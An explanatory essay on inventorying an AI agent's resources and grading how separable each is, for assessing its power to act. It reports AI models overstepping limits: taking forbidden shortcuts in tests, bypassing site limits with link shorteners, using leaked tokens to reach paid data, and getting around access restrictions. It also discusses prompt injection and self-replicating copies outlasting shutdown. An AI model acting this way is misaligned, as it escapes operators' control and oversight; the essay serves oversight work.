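# The resources an AI agent can gain or lose, and how to judge what each adds to its power to act

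## What an agent's resources are and why separability matters

An AI agent is an AI model connected to software that lets it take actions over many steps toward a goal. Its resources are things outside it that it could gain or lose and that expand what it can do, such as tools, computing power, money, people who work for it, and influence over an audience. Judging what a particular agent could do requires examining its resources as well as its model, because the same model can do very different things with different resources.

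Suppose a small firm runs a language model on its own server, with no internet access, and an employee asks it to get a cracked office window replaced. The model can only explain how to measure the pane and draft a message to a glazier. If the firm gives it a web browser, it can compare glaziers and fill in a booking form. With a payment card, it can also pay the deposit. With an assistant to run errands, it can get the pane measured and the door opened for the glazier. None of these additions changes the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training.

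These additions differ in how the agent can gain or lose them. The firm can cancel the card in a minute, and until it does, anyone who copies the number can spend with it just as the agent can. The assistant has to agree to each errand and may resign, taking along whatever he or she has learned about the building. An assessor who lists "browser, card, assistant" knows what the agent has today, but not how easily it could get more of each or how easily someone could take them away.

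### The part of agency that changes hands

In 2024 Owen Cotton-Barratt and Raymond Douglas proposed dividing agency into four features. Goals are what an agent is trying to achieve. Situational awareness is its understanding of the parts of the world relevant to those goals. Planning capacity is the ability to use that understanding to choose actions that further the goals. Implementation capacity, or more plainly "capacity to act", is the ability to bring about effects in the world. The office model's goal is an intact window. Its situational awareness includes knowing which window and what size, its planning capacity lets it decide to measure before ordering, and its capacity to act lies in the browser, the card and the assistant.

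Cotton-Barratt and Douglas accepted that the four resources may be tangled together in many agents, including humans, but claimed that an agent could in principle keep them separate. They pointed to cases in which people already do this. A doctor may run tests, diagnose a patient and plan a treatment that the patient then carries out alone at home. A publicly traded company, as a legal entity, has a goal and can take formal actions, while its board of directors does the planning. A spade supplies only the capacity to act.

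Of the four, capacity to act is the most familiar as something agents gain and lose. Cotton-Barratt and Douglas counted tools and money as clear-cut examples of it and called influence and employees a little less easily separable. They offered this as an observation about everyday cases, with no scale or data behind it, so it is only a starting point for grading resources. Employees are harder to separate partly because they are agents too, and bring some planning and local knowledge as well as labor. Whether the larger agent then includes the employee is a separate question. Even money is less simple than tools, because it generally does nothing until somebody accepts it in exchange for something else.

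The categories also overlap a little. A browser adds to what the office model knows as well as to what it can do, and a hired surveyor would do some of the planning. This overlap is harmless in an inventory as long as the assessor enters each resource once and notes everything it adds.

The holder of a resource is the agent, person or organisation that the resource serves at a given time. The holder need not be the legal owner. For example, an agent can use a company card for an errand while the account belongs to the firm. A resource is separable to the extent that someone can take it from its holder, or the holder can pass it on, and it stays useful afterwards. A newsletter's editor can easily give a stranger the login, but if readers subscribed because of that editor, many will leave and the stranger will have less than the editor had. The newsletter is then only partly separable. A highly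 separable resource is easy for an agent to acquire and, for the same reason, easy to lose to an overseer or a thief.

### Absolute, contextual and reachable capabilities

If the office model can do more without having changed, "capability" must have more than one meaning. *A Causal Framework for AI Regulation and Auditing* (November 2023), by Sharkey, Ní Ghuidhir and colleagues at the AI evaluation group Apollo Research, separates these meanings. It defines affordances as the resources and opportunities for affecting the world that a system has in its present setting. A system's absolute capabilities are everything it could do given any affordances, whether or not it can get them. Its contextual capabilities are what it could do right now with the affordances it has. Its reachable capabilities are its contextual capabilities plus whatever it could do with affordances it could obtain from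 its present setting.

One of their examples is a trained model in cold storage, with its files on a disk and not loaded. The model is absolutely capable of acting as a chatbot, but neither contextually nor reachably capable of it, since a file on a disk can't do anything to get itself loaded. For reachable capabilities they used GPT-4, a 2023 model that might fail to add two six-digit numbers unaided but, if it can browse the web, can find an online calculator to add them. Current models hardly need the calculator, but the same reasoning applies to anything a system can fetch. The line between contextual and reachable capabilities is thin, because a model with an open browser arguably has the calculator already. Which side six-digit addition falls on depends on how many steps fit into "right now", so it helps if an assessor fixes that number beforehand.

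To write the relation between the three in symbols, let B(A) be the set of things a given system could do with a set of affordances A, and let A₀ be the affordances it has today.

- Contextual capabilities are B(A₀).
- Reachable capabilities are the union of B(A) over every A that the system could get to from A₀, counting A₀ itself.
- Absolute capabilities are the union of B(A) over every conceivable A.

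Each set contains the one above it. When the firm gives the agent a browser, the contextual set grows, the reachable set usually grows too, and the absolute set doesn't change. Training, by contrast, can greatly expand a language model's absolute capabilities while its contextual capabilities stay narrow, because a model being trained on a fixed body of text can only output predictions about that text.

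A test result therefore holds for the affordances that the testers supplied. An evaluation of the office model without a browser is weak evidence of what the same model can do with one. Sharkey and colleagues add that behavioural tests can show that a system has an absolute capability but can never conclusively show that it lacks one. A system with few affordances may also be able to gain more. They describe a dangerous system that can only communicate with researchers through a terminal. If it is persuasive enough, it might talk the researchers into granting it internet access, so its contextual capabilities are small but its reachable ones may be large. This is one reason they want an audit before anyone expands a system's affordances.

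*The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), a later work from the same organisation, distinguishes affordances from permissions, which are the authorisations a system has to use its capabilities through its affordances. A system may be able to access and read a social media site but lack permission to post. It may also have permission to post but no access to the site, in which case it cannot use the permission. One of the paper's examples of an affordance is access to cloud account creation and credential management, which a system could use to allocate resources to itself or raise its own privileges. Such access deserves special attention in an inventory because a system can use it to gain other resources.

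Permissions can be technically enforced or only stated in instructions. If the social media site blocks the system from posting, posting is outside the system's contextual capabilities. If the only barrier is a sentence in its instructions, posting is still within its contextual capabilities, and the remaining question is whether the system will obey.

Writers don't all use "affordances" and "capabilities" in the same way. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (2025), which presents a framework for governing AI agents, uses "affordances" for the components and design of a system, and "capabilities" for the actions the system can carry out by itself with the tools and resources it has. This meaning of "capabilities" is close to what Sharkey and colleagues call contextual capabilities. Anyone comparing two assessments should check which meaning each uses.

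### Whether an agent will seek resources

The discussion so far concerns what a system could do. As for what it will do, the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (February 2008) that almost any sufficiently advanced system will try to gather resources, whatever its goal. Omohundro made the same argument in a talk the following month, whose transcript appeared as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). An intelligent system, in Omohundro's sense, takes the actions most likely to accomplish its goal. More space, time, free energy and matter help it do better at almost all goals, so it will try to acquire them, and unless its designers have been careful, it will do so without particular concern for whom it harms. Omohundro's example was a chess-playing robot that tries to steal resources to play more chess. Omohundro called such tendencies drives and held that they will be present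 "unless explicitly counteracted".

*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gave the argument its usual name, instrumental convergence. Some things would raise an agent's chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, and Bostrom infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Even a modest goal may not limit how many resources an agent seeks. An agent that has made the 32 paperclips it was meant to make could use further resources to keep checking the count, as long as it gave up nothing to acquire them. But Bostrom cautions that agents without easy ways to acquire resources may often find it not worth the effort, that competition with other powerful agents complicates matters, and that knowing an agent has such reasons does not make its particular actions easy to predict.

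Bostrom infers what an agent will pursue from what would help it, and critics have attacked that step. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, distinguishes Goal Realization, the claim that something would help an agent achieve its goals, from Goal Pursuit, the claim that the agent will pursue it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank even if sure of getting away with it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law also matter. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, stresses the drawbacks of pursuing useful things. Gallow would find it useful to be a billionaire but is unlikely to try to become one, because the attempt would take more time than the wealth is worth and would probably fail. An agent whose only aim is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible would be irrational to stop and hoard resources on the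 way.

Gallow also tested the thesis formally, by supposing that an agent's desires are picked at random from all possible ones and asking which choices a perfectly rational agent would then favour. Gallow found biases toward leaving less to chance, keeping present desires and having more choices later, but no general bias toward acquiring resources. This weakens the argument for an agent whose desires are completely unknown, an assumption Gallow grants for the sake of discussion. The result is less relevant to an agent whose operator, the person or organisation that runs it, has told it to make a profit, because money is close to being that agent's goal.

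Measurements tend to support the critics, though results vary widely between models. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on simulated office and server work in which a shortcut, such as moving another team's cloud credits without approval, would help to finish the job. In most versions of the tasks, the rules forbade the shortcut. The models took it in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. Two Gemini models accounted for about two thirds of these cases, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 had none. Blocking the legitimate route raised the total across all models from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. *SysAdmin* (Azarm, Wei and Nambiar, 2026) had seven models administer a Linux computer and measured power-seeking, defined to include evading oversight and resisting shutdown as well as acquiring more resources than the task needed. The corrected estimates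 of how often this happened ranged from 0 to about 5% per model.

The two studies count different things, so their similar percentages do not confirm each other, and neither gives a rate that an assessor could apply to a new model in a real business. They do show that the tendency varies by system and by situation. Sharkey and colleagues call such a tendency a propensity and distinguish it from capability, partly because propensity is harder to test. One successful run proves that a system can do something, but showing what it tends to do requires a representative sample of settings.

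### What an assessor has to find out

An assessor of resources needs to establish what the agent has, what it could get, what others could take from it, and what it could still do afterwards. Propensity is tested separately. The office model has a browser, a card with a spending limit and a few hours of an assistant's time. It could get more by renting a server with the card or asking the firm for a higher limit. The firm could withdraw the card, and the glazier's website could block the account. The model could also lose a resource that nobody took, for example if the assistant left.

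What would remain is the least obvious of the four, because resources depend on one another. Without the browser, the model has nowhere to enter the card number, so the card is nearly useless unless the assistant can take it to a shop. An assessor who values each item alone and adds up the results will therefore get the wrong total. What remains also depends on when a resource is removed. If the agent has already spent the card's limit on a year of server rental, cancelling the card does not take back the server.

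The resources to examine are these:

- Tools and accounts, such as browsers, programs for running code, email and the logins that open other services.
- Computing power, without which the model does not run at all.
- Money, whether in a bank account, on a card or in cryptocurrency.
- Hired labour, meaning people who act for the agent and can refuse or quit.
- Influence, which rests on an audience's attention and trust and on the agent's reputation.

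## Listing an agent's resources and grading how separable each one is

An assessor can use the five kinds of resource as headings for an inventory, but still has to decide what belongs in it. The office model runs on a server, follows a page of instructions from the firm and keeps a file of notes about the building. Any of these could count as part of the agent or as something the agent has, and the choice affects how to interpret a test. For example, deleting the notes changes the agent if they are part of it, but leaves the same agent with less if they are a resource. The assessor therefore has to decide first what counts as part of the agent, record that decision and apply it consistently.

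### Where the agent ends

Sharkey and colleagues distinguish a model from a system. A model consists of its weights and its architecture (the design of the network that the weights fill in). A system also includes the system prompt (standing instructions given to the model before any user input), the prompts that link several model calls together, and retrieval databases, from which software fetches text for the model to read. They would audit systems because these additions change what a model can do. For example, a model that cannot attack computers by itself might be able to if its system prompt contained the documentation for hacking software. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) likewise defines an AI agent as a compound software system that contains one or more models, and it uses "tools" for the software that lets the agent act.

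Weights are the easiest item to place inside the agent. They fix the model's absolute capabilities, and if the operator changes them, earlier test results may no longer apply. One could still treat the model as the replaceable part. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, point out that a store of memories may grow for months or years, while operators replace the model that reads it much sooner. The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, argues that people converse with a virtual entity bound to a thread of memory, rather than with the abstract model or the hardware. *The Artificial Self* finds that an AI's boundary can coherently be drawn in many places, including around the single running instance, the model or the persona. These proposals mostly concern what stays the same over time. An assessor wants to know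 what a given model could do with different things around it, so the assessor has to hold the model fixed and vary the rest.

It is harder to say whether the system prompt is part of the agent or a resource. *Agent Identity Evals* (2025) holds that a language model agent is typically constituted by a text stating what it is, which would make the prompt part of the agent. Yet an operator can rewrite that text in seconds, and the character it describes may not survive the change. *The Persona Is Still There, but Who Is Speaking?* (2026) studied long-running agents with personas. The persona was very stable while the system-level instructions kept restating it. Without them, a rich conversation could sustain it for a time, but after a short automated exchange an agent might identify itself as the underlying model. The experiments covered one model family and one software setup, so other agents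 may behave differently. A workable split treats instructions about role and goals as part of the agent, and reference material, such as a hacking manual or a table of suppliers, as a resource, because someone could add or delete the reference material without changing the role.

Scaffolding is the program that calls the model, passes its output to tools and feeds the results back. Sharkey and colleagues count scaffolding prompts among the system's parameters, but they also list "actuators, interfaces, and scaffolding" among the things that determine its affordances. It helps to separate the loop from what the loop can reach. Without the loop, the model only produces text and isn't an agent, so the loop counts as part of the agent. A browser is a separate resource because it can be added or removed while the loop keeps running.

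Accounts are also outside the agent. They exist on other people's computers, the provider can close them, and anyone with the credential (the password, key or token that opens an account) can use them. Computing power is outside the agent too, even though the agent can do nothing without it, just as the air in a room is not part of the people who need it to live. The agent could move to another server and carry on unchanged, and the firm could give the old server to another program.

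### Memory as a borderline resource

Many agents keep what they learn in ordinary text. The agent in *Can an LLM dream?* (2026) runs on Claude Opus 5.5, whose weights do not change during the experiment. Its memory is a list of items that the model reads in full at the start of each simulated day and edits each night. So everything the agent carries from one day to the next is in a file that someone else could copy or erase.

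Philosophers had a similar dispute about people. In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook. When he wants to visit the Museum of Modern Art, he looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, whose memory is healthy, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga. They conclude that Otto believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before he looked, and that part of his mind is in the notebook. Some object that the notebook could be taken away. Clark and Chalmers reply that Inga's access to her memory isn't perfectly reliable either, since a surgeon might tamper with her brain or she might drink too much.

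Clark and Chalmers name four features that make Otto's case a clear one. Otto rarely acts without consulting the notebook when it is relevant, can get at its contents easily, accepts them automatically, and wrote them down after consciously accepting them. They are less sure that the fourth feature is necessary. An assessor can check an agent's files for the same features. According to *Memorix* (2026), agent software loads rule files, such as AGENTS.md, in full before the agent starts work, while ordinary files reach the model only when it opens them. The rule files are therefore much like Otto's notebook, and the ordinary files are more like library books. A note planted by an intruder lacks the fourth feature, and Clark and Chalmers leave open whether Otto would believe an entry that someone else had altered.

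Adams and Aizawa, in *Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, argue that being closely connected to something doesn't make a thing part of it. For example, the neurons leading to a muscle are coupled to the muscle but are not part of it. They ask for an account of what makes a process cognitive, and propose that it must involve content whose meaning, unlike that of written words, doesn't come from social convention. Clark's reply, printed after their chapter, is that a single neuron doesn't think either. For him, the issue is which kinds of coupling make a thing part of a larger thinking system.

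An assessor can leave this dispute open but should note Clark and Chalmers's observation that removing the external part lowers a person's competence just as removing part of the brain would. If an agent performs much worse without its notes, that shows the notes matter, but it can't show whether they are part of the agent or separate from it.

In experiments, memory shaped how agents behaved, which supports counting it as part of the agent, but researchers could also move it from one agent to another. *Reproducible Social Structure Emerges From Free-Form Interaction Among LLM Agents* (Alisch, Murthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated society of fifty agents, each with a fixed persona prompt and a memory that it wrote itself. In one run, the researchers added an agent with a strongly authoritarian persona, then exchanged memories or personas between it and twenty of the others. Either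 exchange moved the recipient about 60% of the way toward the donor on a set of personality measures, and memory moved it slightly farther than persona. When the researchers exchanged the memory and conversation state of two agents and restarted the simulation, each behaved like its donor from the next turn. All twenty pairs involved the same authoritarian agent and the same model, so the 60% may not hold for other agents or models.

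Some designers tell the agent that its files are part of it. Among agents on a social network, *What Do AI Agents Talk About?* (2026) found an identity file that reads "Each session you wake up fresh; these files are your memory". *The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) is stricter, holding that a system that only retrieves notes can appear continuous without having any lasting state that constrains what it says. The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (2025) closely ties memory to the agent's decisions, yet counts changing a shared memory as an action on the environment. That suggests distinguishing notes that only one agent uses from notes that several agents can read and edit.

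The practical course is to give memory its own row in the inventory, mark it as borderline, and test the agent with and without it. An agent can lose its memory and keep its wallet, so a single entry for "the agent's files" would be too coarse. Some of the memory may also be in places that nobody labelled as memory. In *Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary*, Martin, Mince and colleagues (2026) had simple learning programs search a grid for a hidden goal. A program with 16 adjustable weights per action that could see the shortest path earned more reward than one with 64 that could not. The path stood in for internal memory, although nobody had designed it to serve as memory. The office agent's sent emails could do the same. If the firm deletes the notes but leaves the emails, the agent can still work out which glazier it wrote to.

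### The people an agent pays

Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also ask whether the boundary should include the people the agent pays, such as the glazier, so that the whole arrangement counts as one agent with widely scattered parts.

The narrow boundary works better for an inventory, because an inventory should record facts that a wide boundary hides, such as that the glazier has other customers that afternoon and will stop coming when the payments stop. A wide boundary suits a different question, such as what an agent that commissions work from twenty firms brings about in total. Under either boundary, the assessor should count the deposit or the work it buys but not both, because the agent gives up the deposit to get the work.

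Cotton-Barratt and Douglas also ask whether employees, who are agents themselves, can count as part of their employer's capacity to act, and answer that in practice it often makes sense to treat them that way. Clark and Chalmers would go further and allow that a secretary or an accountant may hold some of a person's beliefs, if the person trusts them, relies on them and can reach them easily enough. Employees still have their own aims on both views. The inventory can therefore list the assistant as one of the office agent's resources, with a note of what the assistant wants and could refuse to do. The same applies to a second AI agent that the first one calls on, particularly if someone else runs it.

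### Who controls it, who owns it and whom it serves

After drawing the line, the assessor makes one row for each thing outside it that someone could remove separately. Some rows will cover many abilities. *How are AI agents used?* (2026) studied 177,000 tools built to a common standard for connecting AI models to software, and sorted them by whether they let an agent perceive, reason or act. It found that tools for acting in an unconstrained environment add the most to what an agent can do. For example, a tool that clicks a mouse takes up one row but lets an agent operate almost any program on the screen. The row for such a tool should name the most consequential things it gives the agent access to.

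Each row then needs three names. Control is the practical power to use the resource, title is legal ownership of it, and benefit is a matter of whose ends it currently serves, which identifies the holder. For the office agent the rows might look like this:

| Resource | Control | Title | Benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Server | The firm's administrator | The firm | The agent and the firm's other programs |
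| Payment card | The agent, up to the limit | The firm, whose money it spends | The agent, on an errand for the firm |
| Notes about the building | Whoever can edit the file | The firm | The agent |
| Assistant's working hours | The assistant | Nobody, though the firm has a contract | The agent, on the errands that the assistant accepts |

The party a resource serves can change suddenly, even when its controller and legal owner stay the same. Suppose the agent follows hidden instructions on a web page and uses the firm's card to buy gift vouchers for a stranger. The agent still controls the card and the firm still has title to the money, but the card now serves the stranger. An inventory that lists only an owner would not show this change.

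The sociologist Pierre Bourdieu, in *Forms of Capital* (1986), describes the same gap among people. A group that appoints someone to speak for it gives that person the use of all its members' connections and credit. The delegate gains power out of proportion to their own contribution, and can embezzle it or use it against the group. Similarly, when a firm lets an agent write to suppliers in its name, the suppliers extend credit because they trust the firm. The firm's reputation therefore belongs in the agent's inventory, even though the agent did nothing to earn it.

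Legal ownership can also matter less than it seems. Bourdieu notes that a buyer needs only money to own a machine, but using it requires skill, either the buyer's own or someone else's. If the firm bought surveying equipment for its agent, the agent could do nothing with it until someone operated it. The equipment and the surveyor belong in separate rows, each with a note that it depends on the other.

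### Four questions for grading separability

The assessor first asks whether anyone can remove a resource without the holder's consent, and if so, who can and how fast. For example, the bank as well as the firm can cancel the card, even if the firm objects. The speed of removal matters mainly in comparison with how fast the agent can convert the resource into something else. People's wealth is also easier to lose when it is easy to transfer. Bourdieu, drawing on earlier work, remarks that liquidity made merchants' wealth easier to hand down than land but also more vulnerable.

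The assessor then asks whether the resource would keep its value with a new holder. According to Bourdieu, money, property rights and even titles of nobility can pass at once by gift, sale or inheritance, but skill and cultivation cannot, because each person has to spend time acquiring them. They also decline and die with their bearer. An academic qualification falls in between. It certifies a skill and has value on the labour market, but its bearer cannot sell or bequeath it.

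This contrast needs correcting for AI, because a model's skill is in its weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can have the same skill running elsewhere within hours. The office assistant's knowledge of the building still takes weeks to learn, but the agent's may be a page of text that a second agent can read in a second. So the assessor should ask where a skill is stored rather than assume that it stays with the agent.

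A file can be copied without the copy being useful. Goyal and Ray had two small open models, Llama and Qwen, turn 48 invented histories into memory stores, then had each model answer questions from its own store and from the other's. When the stores were free-form notes, Qwen's accuracy was 13.3 percentage points lower with Llama's notes than with its own, while Llama's was 9.9 points higher with Qwen's notes than with its own. When the stores were records in a fixed format, with a set place for each fact, changing which model wrote them changed accuracy by about a tenth of a point at most. The format suited this task closely, so the result does not show that structured records always transfer well between models.

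How useful a memory is to a new holder also depends on the holder's work. *Memory Transfer Learning* (2026) gave coding agents memories from other kinds of programming work. In the cases where an agent succeeded only with these memories, most of the benefit came from general habits, such as making small changes and testing one's own work, and only 5.5% came from specific programming methods. Similarly, notes on how to deal with tradespeople may help an agent in any office, while the measurements of one window are useful only in the office that has it.

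A third question is whether someone can copy the resource without the holder losing it. Weights, prompts and notes can be copied this way, and the holder may not notice because nothing is missing afterwards. A payment, by contrast, leaves the payer with less money. Credentials fall between the two. A thief who copies the agent's card number gains access and the agent keeps it, but both then spend from one limit. Copying can also destroy value that depends on secrecy, as when a rival learns the discount that a supplier gave only to this firm.

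The last question is whether the resource has a will of its own or depends on people who do. Workers can quit, and people can stop trusting a reputation after its holder has sold it, so they count among those who can take the resource away. Workers may also decline to serve a new holder, so the person who takes over the office lease can't be sure of getting the assistant.

For three of the office agent's resources, the answers could be as follows:

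| Resource | Removal without consent | Value to a new holder | Copying | Own will |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment card | By the firm or the bank, in a minute | Nearly all, until someone cancels it | The number but not the money | No |
| Notes about the building | By anyone who can edit the file, at once | High in the same building, low elsewhere | Yes | No |
| Assistant's help | By the firm or the assistant, after notice or sooner | Depends on whether the assistant agrees | No | Yes |

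An assessor who needs a single grade might call the card highly separable, the notes partly separable and the assistant's help weakly separable. But the record should keep the separate answers, because readers need different ones. An overseer planning to shut the agent down cares most about removal, while someone worried about theft will look at copying and at value to a new holder. Averaging the answers would also make the assistant's help look secure, even though the agent could lose it tomorrow.

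### Two rough measures

Some of these answers lend themselves to testing. The two measures that follow are an illustration with invented numbers, not an established method.

Removal loss is the difference a resource makes to its present holder. To measure it for a browser, the assessor gives the agent 100 tasks with the browser and the same 100 without it. If the agent completes 60 with it and 20 without, the removal loss is 60 − 20 = 40 tasks. The result depends on the tasks, and the loss might be zero on 100 questions about English grammar.

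Retention on transfer is the new holder's gain from a resource divided by the old holder's gain. Suppose a second agent completes 12 of the tasks without the browser and 50 with it, a gain of 38. The first agent gained 40, so retention is 38 / 40 = 95%. The browser is worth almost as much to the second agent as to the first, even though the second agent's total score is lower (50 against 60). The first agent loses its gain of 40 tasks if it handed over the only login, but keeps its score of 60 if the second agent received a copy.

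Goyal and Ray use a published relative of this ratio, which they call Retained Performance After Swap. It divides a model's score with an inherited memory by the same model's score with a memory that it wrote itself, after subtracting what guessing would achieve. The denominator makes a large difference. In their experiment guessing scores practically nothing, so both ratios follow directly from the average accuracies:

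| Memory that changes hands | Retention on transfer | Retained Performance After Swap |
|---|---|---|
| Llama's notes, to Qwen | 90% | 72% |
| Qwen's notes, to Llama | 101% | 126% |
| Llama's fixed-format records, to Qwen | 117% | 100% |
| Qwen's fixed-format records, to Llama | 85% | 100% |

Qwen gets 90% as much out of Llama's notes as Llama does, so the notes keep most of their value when transferred. The 72% arises because Qwen would have written better notes itself. Goyal and Ray similarly found that about 80% of the accuracy missing with notes was lost when a model wrote them, before any other model read them. The 117% and 85% for the records arise because Qwen answers more questions from the same records than Llama does. Retention on transfer therefore depends on both the quality of the resource and the skill of whoever receives it. This makes it an acceptable measure of what a particular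 thief or successor would gain, but a misleading measure of whether the transfer damaged the resource itself.

An operator who deletes an agent's notes but keeps the logs removes less than it seems if the agent can reach and use those logs. When Goyal and Ray tried to repair inherited notes by rewriting them, no attempt reached 90% of the score that the new model achieved with its own notes. With the original history still available, Qwen reached that level for 34 of the 48 histories, at a median cost of about 76 cents. Llama never did, because it ran out of permitted output before finishing.

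### When two tools do the same job

Removal loss is most misleading when the agent has a substitute. Suppose the office agent has a browser and also a small program that can fetch web pages and submit forms. The invented scores are these:

| Tools available | Tasks completed out of 100 | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60 | – |
| Program only | 58 | 2 |
| Browser only | 57 | 3 |
| Neither | 20 | 40 |

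Access to the web accounts for two thirds of the tasks this agent completes, but an assessor who removes one tool at a time finds losses of only 2 and 3 tasks, adds them to get 5, and concludes that web access hardly matters. Even these small losses may not show up, because with 100 tasks and a success rate near 60%, chance typically moves a score by about 5 tasks in either direction. An assessor would need many more tasks or repeated runs to tell a loss of 2 from no loss.

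Martin and colleagues' theory of memory includes a formal counterpart to this. They prove that an observation from which the agent can infer an earlier one reduces the information needed to represent the agent's history. If several observations let the agent infer the same earlier one, however, the extra ones save nothing more. For example, a traveller who has two signposts to the same place can lose either one and still find the way.

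Adding up separate losses can also give too large a total. If 15 of the tasks need both a web connection and the card, the agent loses those 15 when either is removed, and the sum counts them twice. The Shapley value, from cooperative game theory, is a way to divide the total fairly. It averages what each item adds over every order in which the agent could have received them. The browser adds 37 tasks if it comes first and 2 if it comes second, an average of 19.5. The program adds 38 or 3, an average of 20.5, and together they make 40. These shares help describe what the agent relies on, but they don't predict the effect of removing one item. If an overseer takes the browser away, the agent still loses only 2 tasks.

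Testing every combination quickly becomes impractical, because ten resources have 1,024 of them. It is more practical to group the inventory by function and remove each whole group at once, such as every route to the web, every way to pay, or every person who could open the door. The groups have to include substitutes the agent could get as well as those it has, since an agent with a card may be able to rent a replacement for a tool within minutes. Substitutes also matter when an operator considers granting something new. A second route to the web raises this agent's score by only 2 or 3 tasks, but the operator then has to remove two routes instead of one to cut the agent off.

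## Tools, accounts and computing power

To cut the office agent off from the web, the firm has to remove both of the agent's web tools, each of which has several parts. The model only produces text, so other software has to carry out the actions specified in that text.

Suppose the firm wants its agent to book tradespeople in the office calendar. A programmer writes a function that creates a booking, then gives the model a description of the function and of the details it needs, such as a date and a name. To make a booking, the model writes a request in a fixed format, which the scaffolding detects. The scaffolding then runs the function, which contacts the calendar service and sends a credential that a careful setup keeps hidden from the model. The service checks what the credential allows, then makes the booking or refuses. The scaffolding returns the result to the model as text.

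An operator can also connect the agent to a server that offers ready-made functions. The Model Context Protocol is a shared standard for such connections, and the newsletter Resilient Cyber calls it the dominant open protocol for agent tools. The 177,000 tools in *How are AI agents used?* came from public collections of software for this protocol and were published between November 2024 and February 2026. One connection can add many functions, so an assessor should ask for the full list.

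### The software, the credential and the skill

A credential's scope is the range of actions and data it gives access to. If a calendar credential only allows reading, the agent can't book meetings. With an administrator's credential, the same software might let the agent delete the whole calendar.

The operator can remove the calendar function from the agent's list of tools, and the issuer can cancel the credential that gives access to the calendar, either of which takes seconds. The skill of using a calendar stays in the model's weights, so when the operator restores the function, the agent can use it as well as before. An unusual in-house tool that the agent can only use with a manual is a partial exception, because the operator can delete the manual too.

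The remaining skill can also make up for a missing tool. If the agent loses the booking function but still has a browser and a calendar login, it can book on the calendar's website. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes similar workarounds by Claude models. According to Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, Anthropic puts length limits on some tools that fetch web pages, partly to block attacks, and several models got around the limits with free link-shortening services.

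An agent may also find credentials that its operator never gave it, so a list of the credentials supplied may not include all the ones it can use. In one of Anthropic's tests, a local government's property map sent working access tokens to visitors' browsers in a settings file. Claude Mythos 5 used the tokens to query the map's server directly and got data that the public normally has to pay for.

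Accounts often depend on other accounts. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the same model was trying to publish a package on a public software registry. It needed an email address to register, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to get money for a phone number and failed, then found a free email provider it could use. The phone requirement only delayed the model, so an inventory that lists no email account is weak evidence that the agent couldn't open one.

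### Computing power

The office agent can still write to a glazier if it loses its calendar, but it can do nothing without computing power. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (Qu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes four levels through which agents might become independent of their operators. At the first level, a sponsor supplies the accounts, computing power and means of payment, and can halt the agent by stopping its process or revoking its credentials. At the second, the agent earns enough to cover its costs but still depends on a particular host, so anyone who shuts down that host can disable the agent, however much money it has.

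An agent may have two hosts. The office model and its scaffolding share one server, but many agents run their scaffolding on one company's machine and call a model in another company's data centre. Either company can then stop the agent, so the assessor should give each host its own row in the inventory.

When someone stops an agent, its weights and notes remain on disk, so it can be restarted later. Its money stays where it was. Anything it set running elsewhere, such as a scheduled email or a program on a second server, continues without it.

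At Qu and colleagues' third level, the agent starts copies of itself on other hosts, so shutting down one host no longer stops them all. The copies can persist if new ones start faster than others shut them down:

s > d

Here s is the rate at which copies start, and d is the rate at which someone takes them down. In an invented example, each copy starts another every 10 days on average, so s = 0.1 per day. If hosts find and stop a copy after 5 days on average, d = 0.2, and the expected number of copies halves about every week. If they take 20 days, d = 0.05, and the expected number doubles about every two weeks.

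Even in the second case, the copies may die out early. If they start and stop independently at these constant rates, a line that begins with one copy has a d / s = 0.05 / 0.1 = 50% chance of eventually disappearing. For a line that begins with five copies, the chance is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. An early shutdown therefore achieves much more than the same shutdown later.

Real copies would probably not be independent. The copies Qu and colleagues describe carry code and settings from host to host and buy the model's output from an online service. If they all use the same service, its owner could stop them all at once, provided it could recognise them. Copies that also carried the model's weights would avoid this weakness but would need much more powerful hardware.

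### Weights and data

Copying a model's weights, unlike taking a server, leaves the firm with everything it had, and deleting one stolen copy doesn't remove any others the thief has made. Sharkey and colleagues therefore recommend tracking the weights of highly capable systems, so that the locations of all copies are known and secure. An assessor can ask the developer for a list of these locations. Once the developer publishes the weights, no list can be complete, which is one reason to do the audit before release.

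A thief can copy a password as easily as a model's weights, but the password's issuer can make every copy useless at once, because the service checks the password whenever somebody uses it. Ordinary weights work without any such check, so the thief needs only suitable hardware to run them. An operator can keep similar control over data by storing it on its own server and letting the agent query it. If the operator later cuts the agent off, the agent keeps only the answers it has already saved.

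In June 2026, hackers compromised the computer of an engineer at Binance, the world's largest cryptocurrency exchange. The security team noticed, replaced the computer and changed the affected credentials, according to The Block's *Binance says hackers used fake job interview, internal AI tool* (2026). But the intrusion had already exposed information about the engineer's role and colleagues, and changing passwords could not make it secret again. The hackers returned in September through another employee.

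### How fast operators withdraw tools

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it was suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It had found that Claude had submitted real forms, run commands on a university's server and got around access restrictions, in some cases on US government websites. According to ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* (2026), the suspension will last until Anthropic has confirmed that its safeguards and monitoring work.

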